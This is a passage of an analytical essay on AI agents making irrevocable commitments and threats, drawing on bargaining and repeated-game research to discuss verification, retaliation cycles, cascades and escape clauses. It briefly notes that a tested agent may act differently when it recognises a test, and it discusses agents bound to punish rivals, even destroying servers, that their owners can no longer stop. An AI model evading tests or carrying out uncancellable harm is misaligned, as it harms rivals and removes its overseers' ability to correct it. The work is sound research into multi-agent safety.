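Checking for other agents' commitments before making one can also weaken an agent's position, which is Kokotajlo's main worry. If a rival has already committed to demanding 60%, an agent that checks does better, because it gets 40% instead of a fight. But a rival that knows the agent always checks and always gives way has more reason to commit early. In a dispute over how to divide something, a designer may therefore have to accept a worse share in exchange for safety. Checking is less of a disadvantage when a threat is only meant to deter an attack, because the threat has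 to be in place before the target decides to attack, but not before every other commitment.

### Tentative and jointly accepted commitments

If agents can commit themselves faster than others can verify the commitments, a designer can delay when commitments become binding. In a proposal nicknamed "boomerang", after a steering wheel that comes back to the driver who threw it, agents register their commitments on a shared ledger that records their order of arrival. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent can withdraw it before then. Before the delay ends, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on what the other does.

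Suppose A registers a demand for 60% at noon and B registers the same demand a second later. During the delay before the demands become binding, B discovers the clash and seals the instruction "withdraw if A keeps its demand". A keeps its demand, so B's lapses and B takes 40%. Without the delay, both agents would have been committed to their demands one second after noon.

The decisions have to stay secret until the delay ends. Otherwise an agent could immediately announce that it would never withdraw, which would start a new race. The proposal therefore lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. An agent might get around this by publicly instructing a trusted intermediary to seal the decision for it.

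Agents would still race to register first, but the agent that came second would get a poor deal instead of a fight. B could also keep its demand, hoping that A will back down, so the delay allows either side to withdraw but doesn't force it to. The biggest obstacle is that every agent has to use the ledger. An agent that can bind itself instantly on its own hardware has little reason to wait, unless the others agree to penalise commitments made elsewhere.

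A designer can adopt a delay unilaterally by publishing the commitment and making it binding only after rivals have had time to verify it and object. The delay prevents incompatible commitments only if the agent checks for rivals' commitments again just before its own becomes binding, and only with rivals whose commitments it can detect by then. The delay also lets a faster rival commit first.

Alternatively, commitments can become binding only once everyone has accepted them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) builds this rule into a game for learning agents. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The agents must carry out the plan if all of them commit; otherwise, each chooses its action freely.

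They apply the new rules to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players are better off if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. A player who promises to cooperate unconditionally invites the other to defect. Under these rules, neither is bound to cooperate unless the other is too, so a player can no longer profit by defecting against a bound partner. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the best one for both players. In simulated dilemmas, agents trained with this method earned more than agents trained with several other methods, including agents that could pay each other to cooperate.

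With this procedure the 60% demands would do no damage, because the AIs would see that the combined plan adds up to 120%, decline it and propose again. But the procedure protects them only if they cannot also make binding commitments outside it. In the experiments the software prevented such commitments, whereas two companies would have to inspect each other's systems to rule them out.

Few targets would accept a threat aimed only at themselves, so joint acceptance is of little use for one-sided deterrence. It works much better for mutual threats, such as a ceasefire in which both sides accept the same automatic penalty for breaking it. The same text would bind both sides at the same time, so neither would have to guess what the other had already signed.

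## Allowing for hidden resolve on each side

A search for rival commitments can turn up contracts and published threats, but it won't reveal how much loss a rival will bear rather than concede. An agent that underestimates this resolve can start a fight by demanding too much, even if it has read all the rival's actions correctly. A committed agent is the extreme case, because it will bear any loss rather than concede the point it is committed to.

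### Why rivals fight over something they could divide

Fighting is expensive, so two sides that know the cost should be able to find a deal they both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two sides dividing $100, where either can start a fight. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

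The range of acceptable deals can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that two fully rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Each side may also know more about its own willingness to fight than its opponent does, so a state may attack because it wrongly believes that its opponent doesn't care enough to resist.

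But both sides could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, so ignorance alone does not explain it. Fearon argues that each side also wants a better deal, and can get one by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. A state may also hide its strength to protect a planned first strike, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A designer can therefore hope to estimate how often hidden resolve will cause a fight, but not to predict which disputes it will turn into fights.

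### When some opponents really are committed

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A makes a single demand, and if B refuses, they fight. Each side wins half on average, but fighting also does damage worth 0.2 to A and 0.4 to B, so A expects 0.3 from a fight and B expects 0.1. A flexible B accepts any demand that leaves it at least 0.1. A committed B fights unless it gets at least 0.5, however much damage the fight would do to it.

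A can demand 0.5, which both kinds of B accept, or 0.9, which only a flexible B accepts. Let *z* be the chance A assigns to B being committed. Demanding 0.9 then gives A

0.9 × (1 − *z*) + 0.3 × *z* = 0.9 − 0.6*z*

A's expected payoff from demanding 0.9 is more than 0.5 whenever *z* is below two thirds. If *z* is 30%, A demands 0.9 and expects 0.72, and they fight 30% of the time. If B could prove whether it was committed or flexible, A would demand 0.5 from a committed B and 0.9 from a flexible one. A would then expect 0.78, and there would be no fights.

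| Chance that B is committed | A's demand | Chance of a fight | A expects | A expects if B can prove its type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 30% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.9 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Fights become more common as committed agents do, until A becomes cautious enough to offer everyone half.

Every fight in this example is an unwanted execution. Once A discovers that B is committed, it would rather take half than fight, and so would B's owner. In Fearon's model, by contrast, a state that fights prefers fighting to the share its opponent leaves it. B's owner would take anything above 0.1, but can no longer tell the agent to accept such a share. A could avoid the fight by lowering its demand after a first refusal, but an agent that punishes within seconds of the trigger leaves no time for that.

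A's caution also depends on how much a fight would hurt it. If A would lose 10 from a fight instead of 0.2, it would demand 0.9 only if *z* were below about 4%. A threat of devastating harm can therefore work even when the target thinks it is probably a bluff, which also creates a strong incentive to fake such threats.

A commitment deters a target only if the target knows about it. In the original example, a vague suspicion doesn't help either, because A doesn't change its demand until B's credibility reaches two thirds. At 30% credibility, B's owner gains nothing by committing the agent. The committed agent gets 0.1 from the fight, the same as a flexible agent gets by giving in, while A gets 0.3 instead of 0.9. An owner should therefore work out how to prove a commitment before making it.

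### Why B's word is not enough

B could simply tell A that it is committed. But if A believed this and offered half, every flexible B would say the same thing to get 0.5 instead of 0.1. Fearon proves a general version of this result for a model in which one side makes a demand and the other accepts or fights. If announcements cost nothing, the first side makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the same. (The proof assumes that the first side doesn't choose its demand at random.)

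Fearon finds the same difficulty in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but German leaders gave it little weight because they knew that Russia would have had reason to give the same warning if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

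The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he, too, concealed how strongly it supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may therefore not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then, it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if a less determined state might not want to send it. Mobilising troops can make a warning more convincing because it creates a real risk of war, which a state that is willing to fight fears less. But mobilising can also start the war it was meant to prevent, so such signals sometimes increase the overall risk of war.

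Costly signals are less useful for a committed agent. Its owner dislikes a fight as much as the owner of a flexible agent does, but can no longer avoid one. In the example, both owners would get 0.1 from a fight and 0.5 if A believed them, so either would give up as much as 0.4 to convince A. Because both would send the same signals, A can't use them to tell which kind of agent it faces. For that, A needs evidence about the mechanism that binds the agent.

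### How flexible bargainers imitate committed ones

Without such evidence, a few committed agents can change how all the others behave. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) model two bargainers who may each be "obstinate". An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share and accepts only offers that give it at least that much. A flexible bargainer chooses an obstinate type to imitate and then decides how long to keep imitating it. Once it reveals that it is flexible, it has effectively lost, because the other side can hold out for its own full demand.

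The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Levin's lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), give simple formulas for how long this lasts. Suppose both sides demand 60%, each has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and each day of delay reduces the value of any deal by 1%.

A flexible bargainer can give in today and get 0.4. Waiting a day reduces that by 1%, or 0.004. If the other side gives in, the bargainer gets 0.6, or 0.2 more. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other side has a 2% chance of giving in that day. In equilibrium, each side gives in at this rate, which keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

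At these rates, half of all disputes end within about 17 days. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and after about 115 days every flexible bargainer has given in. The 1% of pairs in which both sides are obstinate never agree. A flexible bargainer can expect to get 0.4, the same as if it gave in on the first day. An immediate equal split would give it 0.5.

Small differences in reputation matter a lot. If A has a 1% chance of being obstinate and B still has a 10% chance, A would have to hold out twice as long to convince B that it was obstinate. In equilibrium, A gives in immediately about 90% of the time. A flexible B then expects 0.58 and A still expects 0.4, even though A is probably facing an imitator.

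A developer that sells committed agents to one customer in ten would also affect negotiations for the other nine. Owners of flexible agents could demand more by passing them off as committed, and everyone would wait longer for a deal. However, Abreu and Gul find that the delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become extremely rare. When they are that rare and bargainers can choose from a wide range of types to imitate, the more patient side gets the larger share.

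Their bargainers lose only time, apart from the few pairs who never agree. An agent that threatens to destroy something may not give the other side 115 days to learn whether it is serious. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* studies a threat to leave the negotiations for good. Flexible negotiators can again make this threat credible by imitating obstinate ones. When one side can set a deadline in this way, the model predicts a single, efficient deal, but bargaining power shifts to whoever can influence the deadline.

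### What laboratory tests have found

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory game that included obstinate bargainers. Participants imitated these bargainers, and the data broadly matched the theory. They also found evidence of people who conceded to the other side in their opening demands. A negotiator who assumes that everyone is either bluffing or committed would overlook these people.

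The evidence that private information leads to conflict is weaker. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested this explanation in the laboratory alongside Fearon's other main one, the "commitment problem", in which a side cannot bind itself to keep a promise. For example, a state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise and may prefer to fight now.

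Quek found that the commitment problem made conflict much more common. When power was shifting between the two sides, private information made no significant difference. Quek also compared the experimental results with Japan's decision-making just before the Pacific War and reports that the different methods supported the same conclusion.

This doesn't show that hidden resolve is harmless. A non-significant difference may still be real, and shifting power already gives the two sides a strong reason to fight, which could hide the effects of other factors. In the worked example, power is constant and A is uncertain only about whether B can back down.

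Quek's result suggests that irrevocable commitments may be more useful for promises than for threats. Fearon describes how in 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of Finland's main objections was that Stalin might use the islands to press for more. If he could have made an irrevocable promise not to, the Winter War might not have happened.

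### What A can learn by inspecting an AI agent

The owner of an AI agent can open its code for inspection, which Stalin could not do with his mind. How much an inspection proves depends on which part of the system decides to punish. If that part is a short handwritten program, A's engineers can read every line and check that no instruction cancels the threat.

If a learned model makes the decision, inspecting the model is much less useful. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers set during training. As of 2026, researchers can identify some of what goes on inside large models, but they cannot prove from the weights what one will do in every situation.

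A could test a copy of the agent instead. If the copy punishes all 300 simulated transgressions, A can be 95% confident that it would punish at least 99% of transgressions like those. But A most wants to know what the agent would do in a real crisis, with enormous losses at stake and its owner pleading with it to stop, and this is hard to simulate convincingly. The copy may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

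Even a perfect test covers only the copy that was tested. A can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that two files of weights are identical, but it still needs to know that B's machine is running that file, that the machine controls the punishment, and that nobody can unplug it. Some chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which helps A check what the machine is running if A trusts the manufacturer. The record doesn't show whether someone can unplug the machine or whether its owner has kept a spare set of keys.

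A also needs to know how often the trigger fires by mistake, and A cannot learn this from proof that the agent always punishes when its trigger fires. If the trigger is a learned detector, A may be certain that B cannot stop the punishment and still not know whether obeying would prevent it.

If a designer wants the target to believe the threat, the part that binds the agent should therefore be short, handwritten and separate from any learned model. The owner can then show it to the target without revealing everything else the agent knows. The designer can offer test results for the detector, but these are weaker evidence.

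### When inspection reveals a weakness

Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan understood the two armies much better than Russia did. Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory and refused to compromise. Fearon thinks Japan might have shared its information if this could have changed Russian minds, but the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japan's army. Detailed evidence can also help the opponent, which is why states rarely publish their war plans.

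The same problem can keep an AI agent's code secret. In the worked example, a committed B gains 0.4 if A believes B is committed. If inspecting the code would also reveal a security flaw that let A take 0.45, B's owner would keep the code secret and the fights would continue.

Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, analyse a similar case. One country offers another a share of territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country has a weak point in one of two places. The first would not launch a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point.

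In this case, even a strong country refuses inspection, because being inspected would make it worse off. Economists would normally expect a strong country to invite inspectors, which would make a refusal a sign of weakness. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side disclose its information conditionally. The second country's program examines the one the first country has submitted. If the first country's program is bound to offer a fair split and not to attack the weak point, the second country's program reveals the information. Otherwise it reveals nothing and carries out a punishment chosen in advance. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it could be under the others'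 punishment, including outcomes in which nobody fights.

The proof shows that a peaceful outcome is possible, but not that agents will choose it over the many other outcomes such programs can support. It also relies on another conditional threat, which could be triggered by mistake. In the simplest version, each side punishes any program except the exact one it expects, so a harmless update could set off the punishment. Di Giovanni and Clifton developed a second version that does not rely on exact matches. In 2023, they described the degree of transparency and commitment that both versions require as "inaccessible to current systems".

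Some owners are better off if nobody can reveal anything. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Suppose the defender has an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. On average, the defender's payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the adviser is honest and on its side.

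Private advice can also hurt the defender. In another of their games, a defender who doesn't know the state of the world declines to guess it and gets 3. If an adviser privately tells the defender the state, guessing becomes worthwhile. The attacker expects this and changes its move, and the defender ends up with 2.

Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to show that such losses can occur, so the examples don't show how common they are. In both games, the defender can avoid the loss by committing the adviser in advance to reveal nothing. The attacker has to know about this commitment. Otherwise, it will still interpret silence as weakness or act as if the defender knew the answer.

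An owner of several agents faces the same choice. Suppose a company has ten agents in the position of B, and its rivals know that seven are committed but not which seven. Each rival offers half, so the agents average 0.5. If the committed agents could prove their commitment, rivals would offer the other three only 0.1, and the average would fall to 0.38. If only three of the ten were committed, proof would raise the average from 0.1 to 0.22 and prevent three fights.

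## Preventing one mistaken punishment from starting a cycle of retaliation

The target of a mistaken punishment may have a committed agent of its own. Suppose companies A and B each have an agent bound to knock out the other's servers for a day after any attack. A's agent misreads harmless traffic as an attack and strikes. B's agent correctly detects this strike and retaliates, which gives A's agent a real attack to punish. Only the first strike was an error, but nothing in either program would end the exchange.

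Retaliation makes false triggers more harmful to the committed agent. In the running example with 98% compliance, suppose a wrongly punished target hits back and the committed agent loses another 100. The limit on false triggers then falls from 1.9% of compliant years to just under 1%. If the target also hits back after punishments it deserved, the committed agent loses 400 a century even with a perfect trigger, as much as the flexible agent does.

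### One error in a repeated game

Game theorists study such feuds with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A's points come first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always scores higher than cooperating in a single round, so two selfish players would both defect and get 1 each. Over many rounds, each can threaten to answer a defection with later defections, which may keep both cooperating. Because defecting is both the offence and the punishment, a player cannot tell from the move alone whether the other is attacking or retaliating.

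The harshest such threat is the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose each player's move comes out wrong 1% of the time. The chance of at least one error in a round is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds (1 / 0.0199) on average. After that, each player gets about 1 point a round for the rest of the game.

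Tit-for-tat is much milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s (revisited in Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). But two tit-for-tat players handle errors badly. If A defects by accident, B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns to defect, averaging 2.5 points each per round.

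Only another error can end this. It is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both players defecting, and mutual defection also lasts until the next error. From full cooperation, an error by either player starts the alternation, but only one player's error can lead back, so the pair spends twice as long alternating as cooperating. The same reasoning applies to mutual defection. In the long run, each player averages

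¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Two players who chose their moves by tossing coins would do equally well. Rarer errors delay the decline but don't change the long-run average. With a 1% error rate, the expected score is still about 2.6 in round 50 and 2.4 in round 100.

### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it also forgives a defection with some probability *g*. A higher *g* ends feuds sooner, so it should be as high as deterrence allows. A player who defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If he cooperates in the next round, he faces a punishment with probability 1 − *g*, which leaves him with 0 instead of 3. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

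3 × (1 − *g*) ≥ 2

which means that *g* can be at most one third. A player who always defects would average 1 + 4*g*, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating as long as *g* is below one half, so the limit of one third is the one that matters.

At that rate, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before someone forgives. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) describes a 1992 result by Nowak and Sigmund in which generous tit-for-tat, rather than tit-for-tat, eventually won among competing strategies when errors occurred.

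Contrite tit-for-tat stops retaliation without requiring either player to forgive a defection. If A defects by accident, A keeps cooperating while B punishes it in the next round, and B then goes back to cooperating. Each player gets 5 points in one of those two rounds and 0 in the other, only 1 point less than two rounds of mutual cooperation would have given them.

| Strategy used by both players | Long-run average with 1% errors | Largest one-off gain it deters |
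|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | about 1 | about 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 3 |
| Generous, forgives 1 in 10 | 2.91 | 2.7 |
| Generous, forgives 1 in 3 | 2.97 | 2 |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 3 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly all the points lost to cycles of retaliation and gives up only a tenth of tit-for-tat's deterrence. A designer who is unsure how strongly the target is tempted to defect should start with that rate, because forgiving one in three leaves no margin in this game if the temptation is stronger than expected.

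Contrition seems even better than generosity, but it works only if the player who made the mistake knows about it. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) studied random errors in carrying out a choice and found that generosity works well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition works even better against players who have.

Contrition alone does not solve the problem of false triggers, which are errors of perception. Suppose A cooperates but B's sensor reports a defection. B punishes A and considers this justified. A knows that it did nothing wrong, so it treats the punishment as an attack and hits back. Neither agent believes it has done anything to be contrite about, so they fall into the same alternating retaliation as two ordinary tit-for-tat players. Contrition could still help if both agents had to compare sensor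 records after a strike and B were programmed to accept punishment once the records showed its mistake.

An agent can also try to judge whether a defection was deliberate, as the program described in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) does. Suppose a peaceful partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds and has a 0.1% chance in each round of turning hostile for good. A first defection is then ten times as likely to be an accident as an attack. After two in a row, an attack is about ten times as likely, because the chance of two accidents in a row is only 0.01%. This assumes that errors are independent, which would not hold if a sensor were stuck on "attack" and kept reporting defections by a peaceful partner.

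### What people do when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people cope with such errors. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one.

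The results below come from the sessions in which cooperation was most valuable. "Lenient" means a player kept cooperating right after the partner's first defection, and "forgiving" means a player resumed cooperating after punishing the partner.

| Share of moves reversed | Cooperation overall | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

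Errors made people slower to punish, and many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. They cooperated about as much with one move in 16 reversed as with no errors, but at one in eight, cooperation dropped sharply despite the leniency.

Leniency was also profitable. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would have done against the mix of strategies that people used. In the sessions where cooperation was most valuable and one move in eight was reversed, the most profitable strategy in use punished only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat earned about 2% less, grim trigger 19% less and constant defection 29% less. Tit-for-tat may have come so close partly because the games averaged only about eight rounds, which left little time for long feuds. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the experiment in their paper, *Slow to Anger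 and Fast to Forgive*, and the repeat succeeded.

A strategy that ignores single defections is easy to exploit. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects every other round against it averages 4 points per round, while the strategy averages 1.5. In the experiment, a strategy that opened with a defection and then turned lenient would have earned slightly more than any that people used, but nobody used it. An AI target that can run thousands of trials against a copy of the agent would be much more likely than the participants to find such a weakness. The participants also lost only a few points when they ignored a defection, whereas an agent that ignores the first attack on a power station may lose everything it was protecting.

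Language models may respond to errors differently from people and from each other. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language-model agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents inherited successful strategies. Agents based on Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time, those based on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those based on Gemini often fell below 60%. The experiment measured whether cooperation evolved, not how agents recovered from an accidental defection, and developers have since replaced all three models. But it does show that a designer can't assume another company's agent will be as forgiving as their own. Hammond and colleagues also warn that models trained on human data could learn to be vengeful.

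### Punishing the innocent on a fixed schedule

Punishment can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows that those punished are innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel whose members have agreed to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that someone cheated or that demand was weak.

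The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. If they choose the trigger price and the period well, cheating is never profitable, so every price war is the result of weak demand. Every firm can work this out. They still carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they excused each other whenever they believed that nobody had cheated.

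In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. A price war therefore starts about once a year, and the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none has cheated. These values are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

Every firm in these price wars sees the same price, so each knows that a punishment has begun, why it began and when it will end. The wars do not escalate because no firm mistakes a rival's extra production for a new offence. Two AI agents that rely on private sensors lack this protection. They could get some of it by using a shared data feed as the trigger and publishing the end date of each punishment. The feed would still sometimes be wrong, but the agents would at least agree on whether the trigger had fired.

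A cartel also needs no irrevocable commitment, because each firm does best by raising production once its rivals have. Its price wars end on schedule, whereas an agent that wipes a rival's servers cannot set when the damage will end.

### How a punishment spreads through a network

When many agents are bound to punish, one agent punishing another may trigger a third to punish too. Hammond and colleagues do not model the cascades they warn of, but the arithmetic resembles that of an epidemic. Suppose each agent has ten neighbours with threats of their own, and each neighbour has a 5% chance of reacting to a punishment. Each punishment then causes another 0.5 punishments on average, so one mistake leads to an average of two punishments, including the first. At 9%, the average is ten. At 10% or more, only the size of the network limits the expected damage.

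One agent's commitment can also prompt others to make their own. In a three-player example from *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), the first player binds itself to a move that would hurt the second unless the second also makes a commitment. The second complies, and the second and third players both end up worse off, although the first never threatened the third.

Chains of decisions can also end well. *Stackelberg Voting Games* (Xia and Conitzer, 2010) studies elections in which people vote one after another and anticipate the later votes. The winner can be a candidate who would lose all but one head-to-head contest. But in the paper's simulations, more voters on average preferred the winner under strategic voting to the winner under truthful voting than the reverse. The model covers elections, so it is weak evidence of how often threats would spread through a network.

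A designer can stop a cascade by never letting one punishment count as a reason for another. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes such a rule for the software tools that AI agents share. When a tool misbehaves, the system lowers its trust score and those of connected tools, with smaller penalties for tools further away. Each tool receives at most one penalty per incident, and a penalty that spreads from another tool cannot start a new round of penalties. If every score starts far enough above the cut-off for a ban, a single incident cannot cause the system to ban a chain of tools.

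Penalties from separate incidents still add up, so several failures at once could push a tool below the cut-off. The rule is also harder to apply between rivals. If an agent ignored every strike labelled as a punishment, attackers could falsely use that label, so the agent would need proof of the original offence.

### Feuds that outrun people

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues use the crash to illustrate a feedback loop, in which each trading program's actions change the market that the other programs react to. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances.

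Committed agents could fall into a loop similar to the one in the flash crash, which involved no punishment, and leave people equally little time to react. If two agents answer each other's strikes within a second, they can exchange 300 strikes in the five minutes an operator might need to understand what is happening.

Trading was temporarily halted during the crash, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses between AI systems whose behaviour crosses set thresholds. They also suggest limiting how many agents interact at once. This would also slow a cascade, because each execution could trigger fewer other agents.

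### Choosing the length, size and timing of a punishment

A punishment should last just long enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma share a trigger that fires after 90% of defections and, by mistake, after 1% of rounds in which both cooperate. When it fires, both defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating.

| Rounds of punishment | Average score per round | Largest one-off gain deterred |
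|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.90 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 16 |
| 50 | 2.33 | 59 |

Defecting gains 2 points, so one round of punishment is too short to deter it and two are enough. Ten rounds would deter a temptation eight times as large and reduce payoffs by only 0.14 points a round. When errors are this rare, a designer who doesn't know how tempted the target is can reasonably add some extra rounds. At 50 rounds, though, false alarms eliminate a third of the value of cooperation.

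If each agent answers with more damage than it suffered, a feud grows without limit. If each answers with 80% of the damage it suffered, the feud dies out after causing five times the original damage in total. But if both agents overestimate the damage they suffer by 20%, they actually answer with 96%, and the total rises to 25 times the original. Agents that aim for an equal response and make the same error will escalate.

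How much deterrence is lost with an 80% response depends on how much the target gains from its offence. A rival that destroys servers worth 100 may gain only 20, so an 80% response will still deter it. A thief gains everything the victim loses, so theft will remain profitable unless the agent also recovers the money.

**Pauses.** An hour's wait before each punishment would slow a feud from 300 strikes in five minutes to one strike an hour. The wait can end the feud only if the program can cancel a strike because of something that happens during that hour. For example, the agent could cancel after reading its sensors again, or after the other side admits a mistake and pays for the damage.

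A pause also gives a real attacker time to disable the agent or move its own assets out of reach. If the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding, the probability of punishment in the running example falls from 95% to 85.5%, and the deterrence margin shrinks by the same 9.5 points.

A designer can instead limit the agent to one punishment a month. Two agents with this limit could still feud, but each could strike only once a month. However, a rival that has already been punished could attack without further punishment until the month ends.

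## Writing escape clauses that keep the threat credible

An escape clause is a condition, written into the commitment beforehand, under which the agent does not carry out its threat. For example, an agent might be committed to "If the rival attacks, wipe its servers, unless the backup monitor shows no damage." The commitment is still irrevocable if nobody can later change the threat or the escape clause.

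The escape clause depends only on what the backup monitor shows, so the principal's wish to avoid carrying out the threat can't influence it. If the decision were left to the principal after an alarm, the principal would cancel every execution, justified or not.

### What an exception can save

If the trigger in the running example misfires in 3% of compliant years and compliance is 98%, the committed agent loses about 5.0 a year, compared with 4.0 for a flexible agent, so commitment leaves the agent worse off.

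Now add an exception that stops 90% of false executions and 10% of justified ones. The chance of a false execution, *f*, falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the chance of punishing a real transgression, *d*, falls from 95% to 85.5%. If compliance stays at 98%, the yearly loss is

0.02 × (10 + 85.5) + 0.98 × 0.3 ≈ 2.2

The deterrence margin falls only from 92 to about 85. Gains between those figures may tempt some targets, but commitment is still worthwhile as long as compliance stays above about 96%.

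| False executions stopped | Justified executions stopped | Deterrence margin | Compliance needed to beat the flexible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 92 | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 85 | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 46 | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 81% |

The last exception requires the least compliance but is the least likely to get it, because a target that gains more than about 9 from transgressing has no reason not to. An exception that stops half of the executions after false triggers and half of those after real transgressions works no better than tossing a coin before every execution, so an exception's value depends on whether it separates the two cases.

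### What the target believes about the exception

The target responds to the exception it thinks the agent has. Call an exception strict if it stops 10% of justified executions and loose if it stops 90%, and suppose both stop 90% of false ones. If the target complies in 98% of years when it believes the exception is strict, and in 60% when it believes it is loose, the threatener's yearly losses are:

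| | Target believes it is strict | Target believes it is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **It is strict** | 2.2 | 38 |
| **It is loose** | 0.7 | 8.0 |

The worst outcome by far occurs when the target mistakes a strict exception for a loose one. The target keeps transgressing and the agent keeps punishing it, which does great harm to both. The least harmful outcome is a bluff, in which the target believes a loose exception is strict. The bluff works until the target inspects the clause or sees a transgression go unpunished.

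*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) measures credibility in a similar way. In its model, a central bank announces the best plan it could commit to and then abandons it with a fixed probability. The public knows this probability, and the higher it is, the less credible the bank. The target of a real threat has to guess the probability that the agent will abandon it, and will probably guess high if the escape clause contains words such as "in exceptional circumstances". The clause should therefore be something a short program can check, like the part that binds the agent.

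### Confirmation, delay and expiry

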